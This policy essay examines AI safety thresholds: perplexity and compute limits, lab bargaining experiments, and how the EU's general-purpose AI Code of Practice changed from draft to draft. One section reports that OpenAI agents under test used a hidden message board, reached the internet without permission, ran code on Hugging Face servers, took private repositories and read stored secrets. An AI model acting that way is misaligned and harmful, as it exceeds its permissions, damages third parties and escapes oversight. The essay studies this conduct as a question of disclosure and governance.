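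In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be or whether current tests would detect them. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

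A limit on pretraining loss is attractive to negotiators because, unlike a capability threshold, it does not require them to decide in advance which dangers to test for. OpenAI's publication of data on 13 models also let outsiders find a change in how fast loss was falling, which they could not have found before. Analysing the data for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, a fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years, and at the later one about eight months.

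OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not propose a figure for that limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), describes them. Loss does not capture a model's gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. Developers can change the loss figure by altering the mix of training data or the evaluation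 format. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

For the first drawback Kaplan had figures, including some for OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

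A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. These cases are good evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's full proposal, which combines perplexity with other measurements.

Another difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. As an invented example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one company's system splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's splits it into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 per token would apply to the second model but not the first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison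 would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Kaplan also thinks the two companies' loss levels can't be compared, because each measures loss on its own code, and would compare only the slopes.

Both companies gave reasons that others can test, though each may favour a measure that suits it. OpenAI proposed one that, applied naively, would bind its rival first. Anthropic prefers a combination of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research, and itself calculated the capability index in the table. An independent body could solve the token problem by running every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters.

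That body would need access to models that the public cannot use. 机器之心 points out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A regulator who tested only released models would have been judging older technology.

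Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that officials adopted compute thresholds largely because they suit the way officials already enforce export controls. Inspectors can count chips at a port and audit a data centre, but they have no comparable way to inspect a user's intentions or deployment setting. Dangerous systems can also fall below a compute threshold. The Ukrainian military, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware.

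Gupta and Reddie also argue that when compliance depends on assets few firms hold, those firms gain influence over what evidence exists and which risks receive attention. A threshold is also easy to bargain away when its purpose is poorly defined. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of chips and models according to compute. Within four months, under a new administration, it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. In Gupta and Reddie's view, the department never had to show that the danger had receded, because nobody had specified what the danger was.

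One proposal is to test continually for defined harmful capabilities, looking at data and algorithms as well as compute. This would catch small dangerous systems, but it would make regulators more dependent on access to the models themselves. Compute is also harder to inspect than the proposal suggests. An auditor can't tell from seeing a data centre how many operations went into a particular model, as the years of mistaken estimates for Claude show.

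### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

The events of 2026 left an unusually detailed record of what people inside a developer knew and when. Much of it comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which Sabin summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board during testing, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

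In July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees had also emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation that appears in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, reports that the two employees said no extra controls followed. An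 OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and had slowed some of its AI work.

These warnings may look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A large laboratory presumably generates many alerts and worried emails, and outsiders don't know how many came to nothing. The dates are more certain. About eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and 21 July, when Axios reported OpenAI's statement that one of its models had caused the breach. The earlier signals became public five weeks after that. Basu notes that the investigation into the emails came out on 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the White House Accord. That was too late for public knowledge of the emails to affect the text.

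The record also shows that the information was spread across different people at OpenAI. One team saw the behaviour in May, on-call staff handled the alert in June, and executives received the emails. Perhaps nobody with the authority to stop the tests had all of it. A threshold that takes effect when "the developer" knows something will not work well if the knowledge stays with a junior team.

Other companies came forward only after OpenAI's case was public. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and 杨 also names Google. Models of disclosure would predict this delay. Before July, few outsiders had reason to ask about such incidents, so a company lost nothing by staying silent, but afterwards customers and officials knew what to ask.

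The law does not reliably require developers to tell regulators what they know. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the model that OpenAI chiefly blamed was an internal research model, which Europe's rules may not cover. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not confined to internal use, which may explain why the Act applied. The Act might not apply to an identical breach by an unreleased model alone.

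### What outside evaluators can see

Governments have set up their own bodies to test frontier models, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of their early access came through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American body's predecessor examine major new models before and after release. Under such agreements, the company can influence which version the testers receive, how long they have to test it and which safeguards stay on.

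The terms of testers' access affect what a test can show. Testers who have a few days with a finished product, with its safety filters on, may miss a dangerous ability that users discover later. Google DeepMind has at times let external testers turn its safety filters down or off, and finding no danger under those conditions is more reassuring.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, directly or through independent experts, if documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power addresses the weak point in the disclosure models, because a company can no longer hide a bad result by claiming it never ran the test. The power is much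 less useful if the model has never been released and is not covered by the Act.

Some developers are now offering more than the law requires. The White House Accord calls for outside evaluators, though it is only one page long. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories. The company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

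Evaluators with that access would know which tests Anthropic had run, and might have noticed something like the message board in May instead of reading about it in August. How much this helps regulators depends on whether the evaluators can publish a finding over Anthropic's objections and whether Anthropic can remove them afterwards. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic can threaten to end it, so evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to be careful about what they publish.

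## Laboratory experiments on bargaining and uncertain thresholds

The bargaining and disclosure models assume that people work out what is in their interest and do it. Economists can test this by paying volunteers to play simplified negotiations, changing one rule at a time and comparing the results with the models' predictions. Most of the relevant experiments concern climate change or the division of a budget. There seem to be few studies of negotiations over AI policy, and most of them use language models as the negotiators.

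### A danger point that nobody can locate

In a threshold public-goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund reaches a certain total, the group avoids a loss. Otherwise everyone suffers the loss, including those who contributed. That total represents a danger point that exists whatever the players decide, such as a climate tipping point. An AI safety threshold differs because people choose it, usually without knowing where the danger begins.

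In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how precisely players knew the threshold for avoiding a loss. They put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the project paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. (A separate €20 fee ensured that nobody lost money overall.) Before buying, the players proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution. The pledges were visible to everyone but not binding.

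In one version, the threshold was fixed at 150 chips. In the other four, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range centred on 150 after the players had contributed. The fixed version and the one with the widest range came from *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by the same economists.

The theory predicts that contributions will collapse suddenly once the range of possible thresholds becomes too wide. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide and the group's total lies within it, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50, so a self-interested player will buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75, and the player won't buy it. Buying stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips, which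 is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip (15 / 0.95).

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% |
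| 135 to 165 | none | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none for certain; one had a 7% chance | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% |

Each version had only ten groups, but the difference between the two sides of the dividing line is far too large to be chance. Players on the wrong side also gave up a lot of money. With the widest range, if every member of a group had bought 20 chips, the group would have been certain to avoid the loss and each member would have ended with €10. Members of a group that bought only the cheap chips ended with nothing beyond the fee.

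Pledges rose slightly as the range widened, while contributions fell by half. In a questionnaire afterwards, most players with narrow ranges said they had pledged to show what they intended to do, while most with wide ranges said they had pledged to get others to contribute. An ambitious promise from an AI developer is therefore weak evidence of restraint, particularly when nobody knows where the danger starts.

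An exact number such as 10^26 operations does not solve this problem, because it does not mark the point where harm begins, and uncertainty about the harm is what mattered in the experiment. A precise legal line can replace a known danger point only if crossing it carries its own penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate, and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In AI policy, a backstop could provide that penalty.

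The dividing line also moves with the size of the loss. If the players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158 chips under the formula, and they could have kept cooperating even with the widest range. Two developers facing the same uncertainty might therefore behave differently because one expects a catastrophe and the other a setback. Earlier research cited by Barrett and Dannenberg suggests that uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If that holds for AI, research that narrows down where dangerous capabilities begin would help negotiators more than better estimates of the damage.

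*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and concludes that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

### Unequal players and non-binding pledges

The Magdeburg students all began with the same amount, but AI developers differ greatly in resources. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, studied inequality in a similar game with a known target. They divided 240 students into groups of six, gave each student €40, and asked each group to invest €120 over ten rounds. Each player could invest €0, €2 or €4 per round. A group that missed the target had a 50% chance of losing everything its members had left.

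A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the equal version, it took €2 a round from everyone. In the unequal version, it took €4 a round from half the players and nothing from the rest, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. If everyone then paid €2 a round, a poor player would finish with €14. A poor player who paid nothing and gambled on keeping the €28 would also finish with €14 on average, so the poor had no financial reason to accept equal payments and gained from success only if the rich paid more.

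Without communication, five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. In other groups, players could announce their planned investments twice, and seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups reached the target. The rise from two to six is large, but with so few groups it could be due to chance (p = 0.085 on a one-sided test).

Players mostly kept these non-binding pledges. In the last three rounds, unequal groups pledged €32.6 on average and invested €31.8. This agrees with the top rows of the table above, where players also knew the danger point exactly or almost exactly. Pledges seem to work when they help people coordinate on something they already have reason to do.

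Rich players gave more early on in groups that succeeded. In round four, the first in which players had a choice, they gave €3.17 on average, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. The closest parallel in AI would be a leading developer that restrains itself first and hopes others will follow. But the experimenters did not assign generosity at random, and groups with generous rich players may have been more cooperative anyway. Players also disagreed about what was fair, with 90% of the poor thinking the rich should contribute more, compared with 62% of the rich.

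In both games, as with pollution cuts, only the total counts, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one, but a careful AI developer often cannot make up for a reckless one. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, another group experiment, found that communication encouraged cooperative players to persevere but had no effect on genuine free riders. Talks may therefore have the most effect on developers that were already inclined to be careful.

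### What the author of a proposal gains

Bargaining theory predicts that whoever writes the first draft of a threshold will do very well. The standard model, which Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989, describes a committee dividing a budget by majority vote. *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014) tested it with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Groups of five divided 250 tokens, worth $5. A computer picked one member to propose a division, and if fewer than three members voted for it, the budget shrank by a fifth and the computer picked again.

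A member who rejects a proposal can expect an average of 40 tokens, a fifth of the remaining 200. The proposer should therefore offer two members 40 tokens each, keep 170 and give the other two nothing. Under a unanimity rule, the proposer needs all four votes and can keep only 90. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, also ran the unanimity version. In both studies, some groups could send messages before the vote. The figures below cover proposals that passed at the first attempt in the last five games.

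| Voting rule | Messages allowed | Proposer's predicted share | Proposer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | no | 170 | 110 |
| Majority | yes | 170 | 144 |
| Unanimity | no | 90 | 64 |
| Unanimity | yes | 90 | 50 |

Proposers gained in three of the four cases, but always less than the theory predicts. The same was true in earlier experiments. In a 2003 study by Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer, proposers took $9 to $10 out of $25, against a predicted $17. Students who played 30 games instead of 15 still took only about 105 tokens, so practice didn't close the gap.

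Under majority rule, messages helped the proposer because the other members competed to be included in the coalition. Most wrote privately to offer their vote for a price, and some lowered the price when the proposer haggled. *Communication in legislative bargaining* (Baranski and Kagel, 2015) found the same competition. Members whose votes the proposer didn't need usually got little or nothing, even though they could send messages. Civil society groups that can comment on AI safety thresholds but can't block them are in much the same position.

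When every member had a veto, the messages had the opposite effect. Players wrote mostly to the whole group and appealed to fairness, and 94% of the proposals that passed immediately split the tokens equally. Without messages, 44% of first proposals under unanimity failed, and the groups lost about 15% of the budget to delay. With messages, delays fell to 7%. Openness alone probably doesn't explain the equal shares, because players under majority rule could also have written to everyone but chose not to. Publishing the correspondence might therefore not make the result fairer in a negotiation that can be settled without some of the parties.

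Other experiments compare the power to propose with the power to veto or amend. According to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), Kagel, Sung and Winter found that a veto was worth more than the right to propose. Fréchette and colleagues found that proposers kept less if another member could amend the proposal before the vote, though agreement took longer. A government that drafts a pledge may therefore have less influence over it than a company whose signature the pledge needs.

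Dividing tokens is an imperfect model of choosing a safety threshold, though, because a threshold is a point on a scale. An experiment by Christiansen and colleagues, also in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, comes closer. Three players chose a policy from a scale, and each preferred a different point. When they could also divide some money among themselves, first proposals passed more often, but the policy moved away from the middle player's choice. In AI talks, a government contract or a later deadline could serve the same purpose as the money, and a researcher who looked only at the threshold would not see why it had moved.

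### Exercises and simulations on AI policy

Officials and company staff sometimes take part in structured discussions of AI limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed-door session of the seventh Athens Roundtable, an AI policy event, where 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify unacceptable risks. They included people from frontier AI companies, national AI safety institutes, civil society and the OECD. These are the right participants for a bargaining experiment, but the session was a consultation. It had no comparison group negotiating under different rules, so we can't tell how much a company's outside option or a veto would have changed the list of risks.

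The organisers of a session at a 2026 UN forum want governments to stress-test rules in simulations with many kinds of participant before adopting them. This is so far only a proposal, set out in *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment*, a publication of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

Simulations with language models are cheaper to run. In *NomicLaw* (2025), several models write laws for four AI-related dilemmas. In each of five rounds, every model proposes a rule, justifies it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points and a tie earns 5. The game can show which rules and arguments models tend to choose, but it can't measure the relative bargaining power of developers, regulators and the public because no model represents them.

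*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) uses language models as players in a game about regulation. A regulator either trusts developers or demands verification before release, a developer moves quickly or cautiously, users adopt or reject the product, and commentators investigate the developer's claims. Because the regulator has only two options, the players cannot bargain over how strict a threshold should be. They also produce no drafts that a researcher could check for drift. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) also study language models as players in regulation games in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*.

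*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) uses a setup closer to a real discussion, in which language-model agents interview representatives and then debate AI policy with one another. Each agent keeps a private scratchpad for plans and gives a short reason for every message. Researchers can compare an agent's plans with its public position, which they can rarely do with human negotiators, though the notes may not reflect what produced a message.

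All these simulations may reproduce what people have written about such talks instead of what people would do in them, because language models learn from text that includes published arguments about AI regulation and probably the bargaining literature. Many of these models also come from companies with a stake in the rules.

A more informative experiment would recruit officials and company staff, assign each side a payoff if talks fail, and randomly vary the chance that failure leads to a law. The bargaining formula predicts how much stricter the agreement becomes as that chance rises, so the results could contradict it.

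### How far the results carry over

*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* defends laboratory tests on the modest ground that a theory that fails in the simplest setting deserves serious doubt in a complicated one. By that standard, the exact size of the proposer's predicted advantage is already doubtful. A theory that passes in the laboratory may still fail outside it, as Tavoni and colleagues acknowledge when they urge caution about applying their results to climate talks.

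The games resemble threshold talks in structure, and the instructions for the poker-chip game never mentioned climate change, so its results should apply to AI about as well as to climate. However, the players were students who typically stood to win or lose about €15 or $20. Professional negotiators understand their interests better and have far more at stake. They also routinely talk in private, so the experiments that allowed messages probably predict their behavior better.

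Lobbying is harder to reproduce in the laboratory, because players take the payoffs and the voting rule as given and wait for a computer to choose the proposer, whereas companies spend heavily to change all of these. In a later series of experiments, Agranov and Tergiman studied repeated bargaining in which the power to propose depended on the players' own behaviour. The standard predictions had explained some of the results when a computer chose the proposer at random, but they failed in this setting. AI developers and governments also meet repeatedly, so they can build alliances or punish a broken promise. The students in the budget games were anonymous and changed groups after every game so that they could not do this.

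The laboratory results on pledges are probably too optimistic for AI developers, who can often hide what they do from each other. In the game with rich and poor players, everyone learned after each round what every other player had paid. A developer usually cannot see whether a rival has run a promised test or paused a training run, so it has less reason to trust the rival's pledge and less to fear from breaking its own.

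## The EU Code of Practice, draft by draft

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a fuller test of drift than a laboratory game does, because its writers published three drafts before the final text and explained many of their changes. Its safety chapter applies to models above a compute threshold that politicians had bargained over in 2023.

### How 10^25 became the line

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI such as recruitment and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 put such models on the agenda, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the companies that build them. France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper in November 2023 that the Act should regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany,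 two young developers that their governments hoped would rival American companies, also lobbied against binding rules on models. The large American companies fought such rules too, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl.

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, after a 36-hour session. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have some duties, such as documentation. The heavier duties for "systemic risk" would be presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold was a tenth of the 10^26 set in an American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

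By outside estimates, only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded 10^25 at the time. No model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released came close, so the compromise at first spared the companies whose governments had resisted. That outcome is consistent with bargaining, but a line meant to pick out the most capable models of 2023 would have fallen in much the same place without lobbying. The three governments also got part of what they wanted on codes of conduct, because the Act left the detail of the heavier duties to a code of practice. But companies did not write that code, and the duties behind it are binding.

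The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) assumed that few companies would be in scope. It warned that if this proved wrong, the drafters might have to restructure the text, with lighter duties for less dangerous models. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) treated the assumption as confirmed by information from the Commission. The estimate of about 33 models above the threshold appeared four months later, a week after the final text.

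As of 27 July 2026, Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, although legislators amended other parts of the Act that month. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the European threshold but below California's.

The second draft asked companies to estimate a model's compute before training and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the figure exceeded the 10^25 threshold. Some respondents objected that this created a new duty to estimate compute. The drafters replied that nobody starts such an expensive training run without knowing roughly how much compute it will need, but the third draft asked for an estimate only where a company had reason to expect a model to exceed the threshold. Neither draft required companies to notify the Commission of models they would not release in the EU. The third draft only asked them to "consider" doing so for models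 in significant internal use, a category that includes the research model OpenAI chiefly blamed for the Hugging Face breach.

### Who could reach the drafters

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, chose the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and lack of financial interests. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett, was one of Schaake's vice-chairs. The experts therefore had their own views on thresholds, which could have changed the text without pressure from anyone.

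The drafters worked quickly. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants had until 15 January, over Christmas, to comment on the second draft, and 19 days to comment on the third. An initial consultation had drawn 427 submissions, and the surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the final text was published on 10 July.

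All of the roughly 1,000 participants could send written comments and attend working-group meetings. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 American companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half of the total. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the organisers had promised to send minutes of these workshops to the other participants but did not.

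In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office usually took the top ten, though some sources said it sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves and could respond to a speaker only with an emoji. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one after the third draft. A representative of Article 19, a free-expression group, recalled the organisers telling them that only minor changes were still possible.

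Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and many of its sources were anonymous participants with grievances. The Commission rejected its conclusion. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes a spokesperson who denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same channels. The claim about channels seems to conflict with the Commission's own announcement. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offered dedicated workshops to developers and to member states, but said only that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that use the models. The campaigners therefore have the better evidence on whether access was unequal. The Act also gives civil society a lesser role than developers.

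Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, with about 30 taking part alongside hundreds of other organisations. But participants did not vote on the text, so numbers mattered less than the chance to explain a problem directly to the people writing it. One source at a non-profit claimed that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined.

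The AI Office also hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. According to the investigation, the consortium organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several of the developers, and the think tank's corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Nobody has shown that the consortium slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but might be a political problem.

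Access narrowed further after the drafters finished consulting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) reported in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and showed only them the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which argued for stronger rules in the debate.

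### What changed between drafts

The safety chapter of the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), differs from the earlier drafts in what companies are asked to assess, who checks the assessment, and who can read it. The law firm Latham & Watkins listed the systemic risks named in the first draft, and the drafters' notes in the second draft describe the other provisions.

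| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | One of six systemic risks | One of five risks that every company must treat as systemic (illegal discrimination only) | Optional, unless foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities | Not on the compulsory list, but companies must draw on it when listing possible risks |
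| Outside evaluation before release | Some outside assessment, with little detail on who qualifies | Compulsory if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | Compulsory for every identified risk from November 2025, unless the model is similar to a safe one | Compulsory in some circumstances, with an exemption for similarly safe models |
| Publication | Model reports, with less room for redaction | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries, and only where necessary |
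| Risk tiers | Requirements scattered through the text | Company sets the tiers, on a common scale where possible | Company sets the tiers, with no common scale | Company sets the tiers, which must refer to capabilities |
| Report to the AI Office | Companies feared a duty to report before release | Due by release | Due by release | Due at release or shortly afterwards |

The Code calls a developer-set threshold a "risk tier". In every version with detailed rules on tiers, the company chose the level, but the drafts differed in how far one company's choice could be compared with another's. Under the second draft, companies would have defined their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible and followed any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The drafters removed the common scale from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom that the same provision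 gave companies to define tiers in different ways. They could equally have resolved the contradiction by reducing that freedom.

Under the final text, developers' tiers must be "appropriate". The glossary links that word to best practice, the state of the art or something better, and defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. Developers therefore help set the standard by which the AI Office will judge them. They must still justify their tiers, allow a safety margin for errors in testing, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

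Some provisions became stricter. The second draft required companies to keep documents about serious incidents for at least 12 months. Stakeholders called this too short, so the drafters raised it to 36 months in the third draft and five years in the final text. The rules on outside evaluation after release also became more detailed. Companies must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company cannot normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the stated rules. Models that are similarly safe to or safer than an existing one are exempt.

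### Whose positions the changes match

The best-documented case is discrimination. Before the third draft, Google and Microsoft each sent EU member states a paper arguing that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both papers and found that they made the request in identical words. The third draft moved this risk to the optional list.

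Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Google and Microsoft coordinated. They may have, or both may have copied a trade association's text. Either way, the two papers are evidence of one shared position, not two independent ones. They also show that the companies had put the request in writing before the drafters made the change, as the test for drift requires. This does not prove that the request caused the change, since the drafters might have agreed with the companies for reasons of their own.

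The drafters explained that they wanted the list to cover only risks specific to the most advanced models, and that they thought other parts of the AI Act, along with EU laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with the rest. This argument has some force, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and a biased hiring tool can run on a much weaker one. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the second draft had pointed out that one model's bias can spread to the many products companies build on it.

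The Act's definition was the same in December, when discrimination was still on the list, so it alone cannot explain why the drafters had changed their minds by March. Lobbying might explain the change, as might the extra time, since the drafters had warned in December that they had not yet considered every part of the text properly.

Civil society groups protested to the Commission that the third draft made protection against abuses of fundamental rights voluntary, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". The final text restored a little of what the protesters had lost, although the campaign group Article 19 had been told to expect little at that stage. The third draft had listed non-discrimination for "potential consideration", but under the final text companies "will draw upon" it, among other examples, when compiling possible risks. A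 company can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

Each new draft moved closer to developers' position on publishing model reports, and the drafters openly gave part of the reason. They eased the requirement in the second draft after developers called publication too burdensome. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, then criticised the second draft's transparency duties as excessive and beyond the scope of the Act. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk, which the drafters said fitted the Act better. Both the change and the stated reason matched the industry's position. However, the drafters described publication as common practice in the industry, so the second draft would not have required much of most developers, and the later change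 mainly left them free to stop publishing.

The timing of reports to the AI Office also moved in developers' favour. Developers worried that requiring a report before release would amount to prior approval, so the second draft made it due at release. According to Soder and Prović, the final text allows some companies to submit it shortly afterwards. Officials may therefore read that a model is dangerous when the public is already using it.

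Outside evaluation is an exception to this pattern. The industry paper opposed compulsory third-party assessment because it might expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. Developers also told the drafters that there were too few qualified evaluators, while other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. The second draft favoured developers by limiting the duty to certain risks and letting a company that found no evaluator rely on its own tests, provided it explained why. The third draft applied the duty to every identified risk by default, and a company that found no evaluator now had to count the missing evaluation as a source of additional risk. The system was still compulsory, but developers got a delay until November 2025, exemptions for models similar to safe ones, and the right to turn down evaluators who would not protect confidential information.

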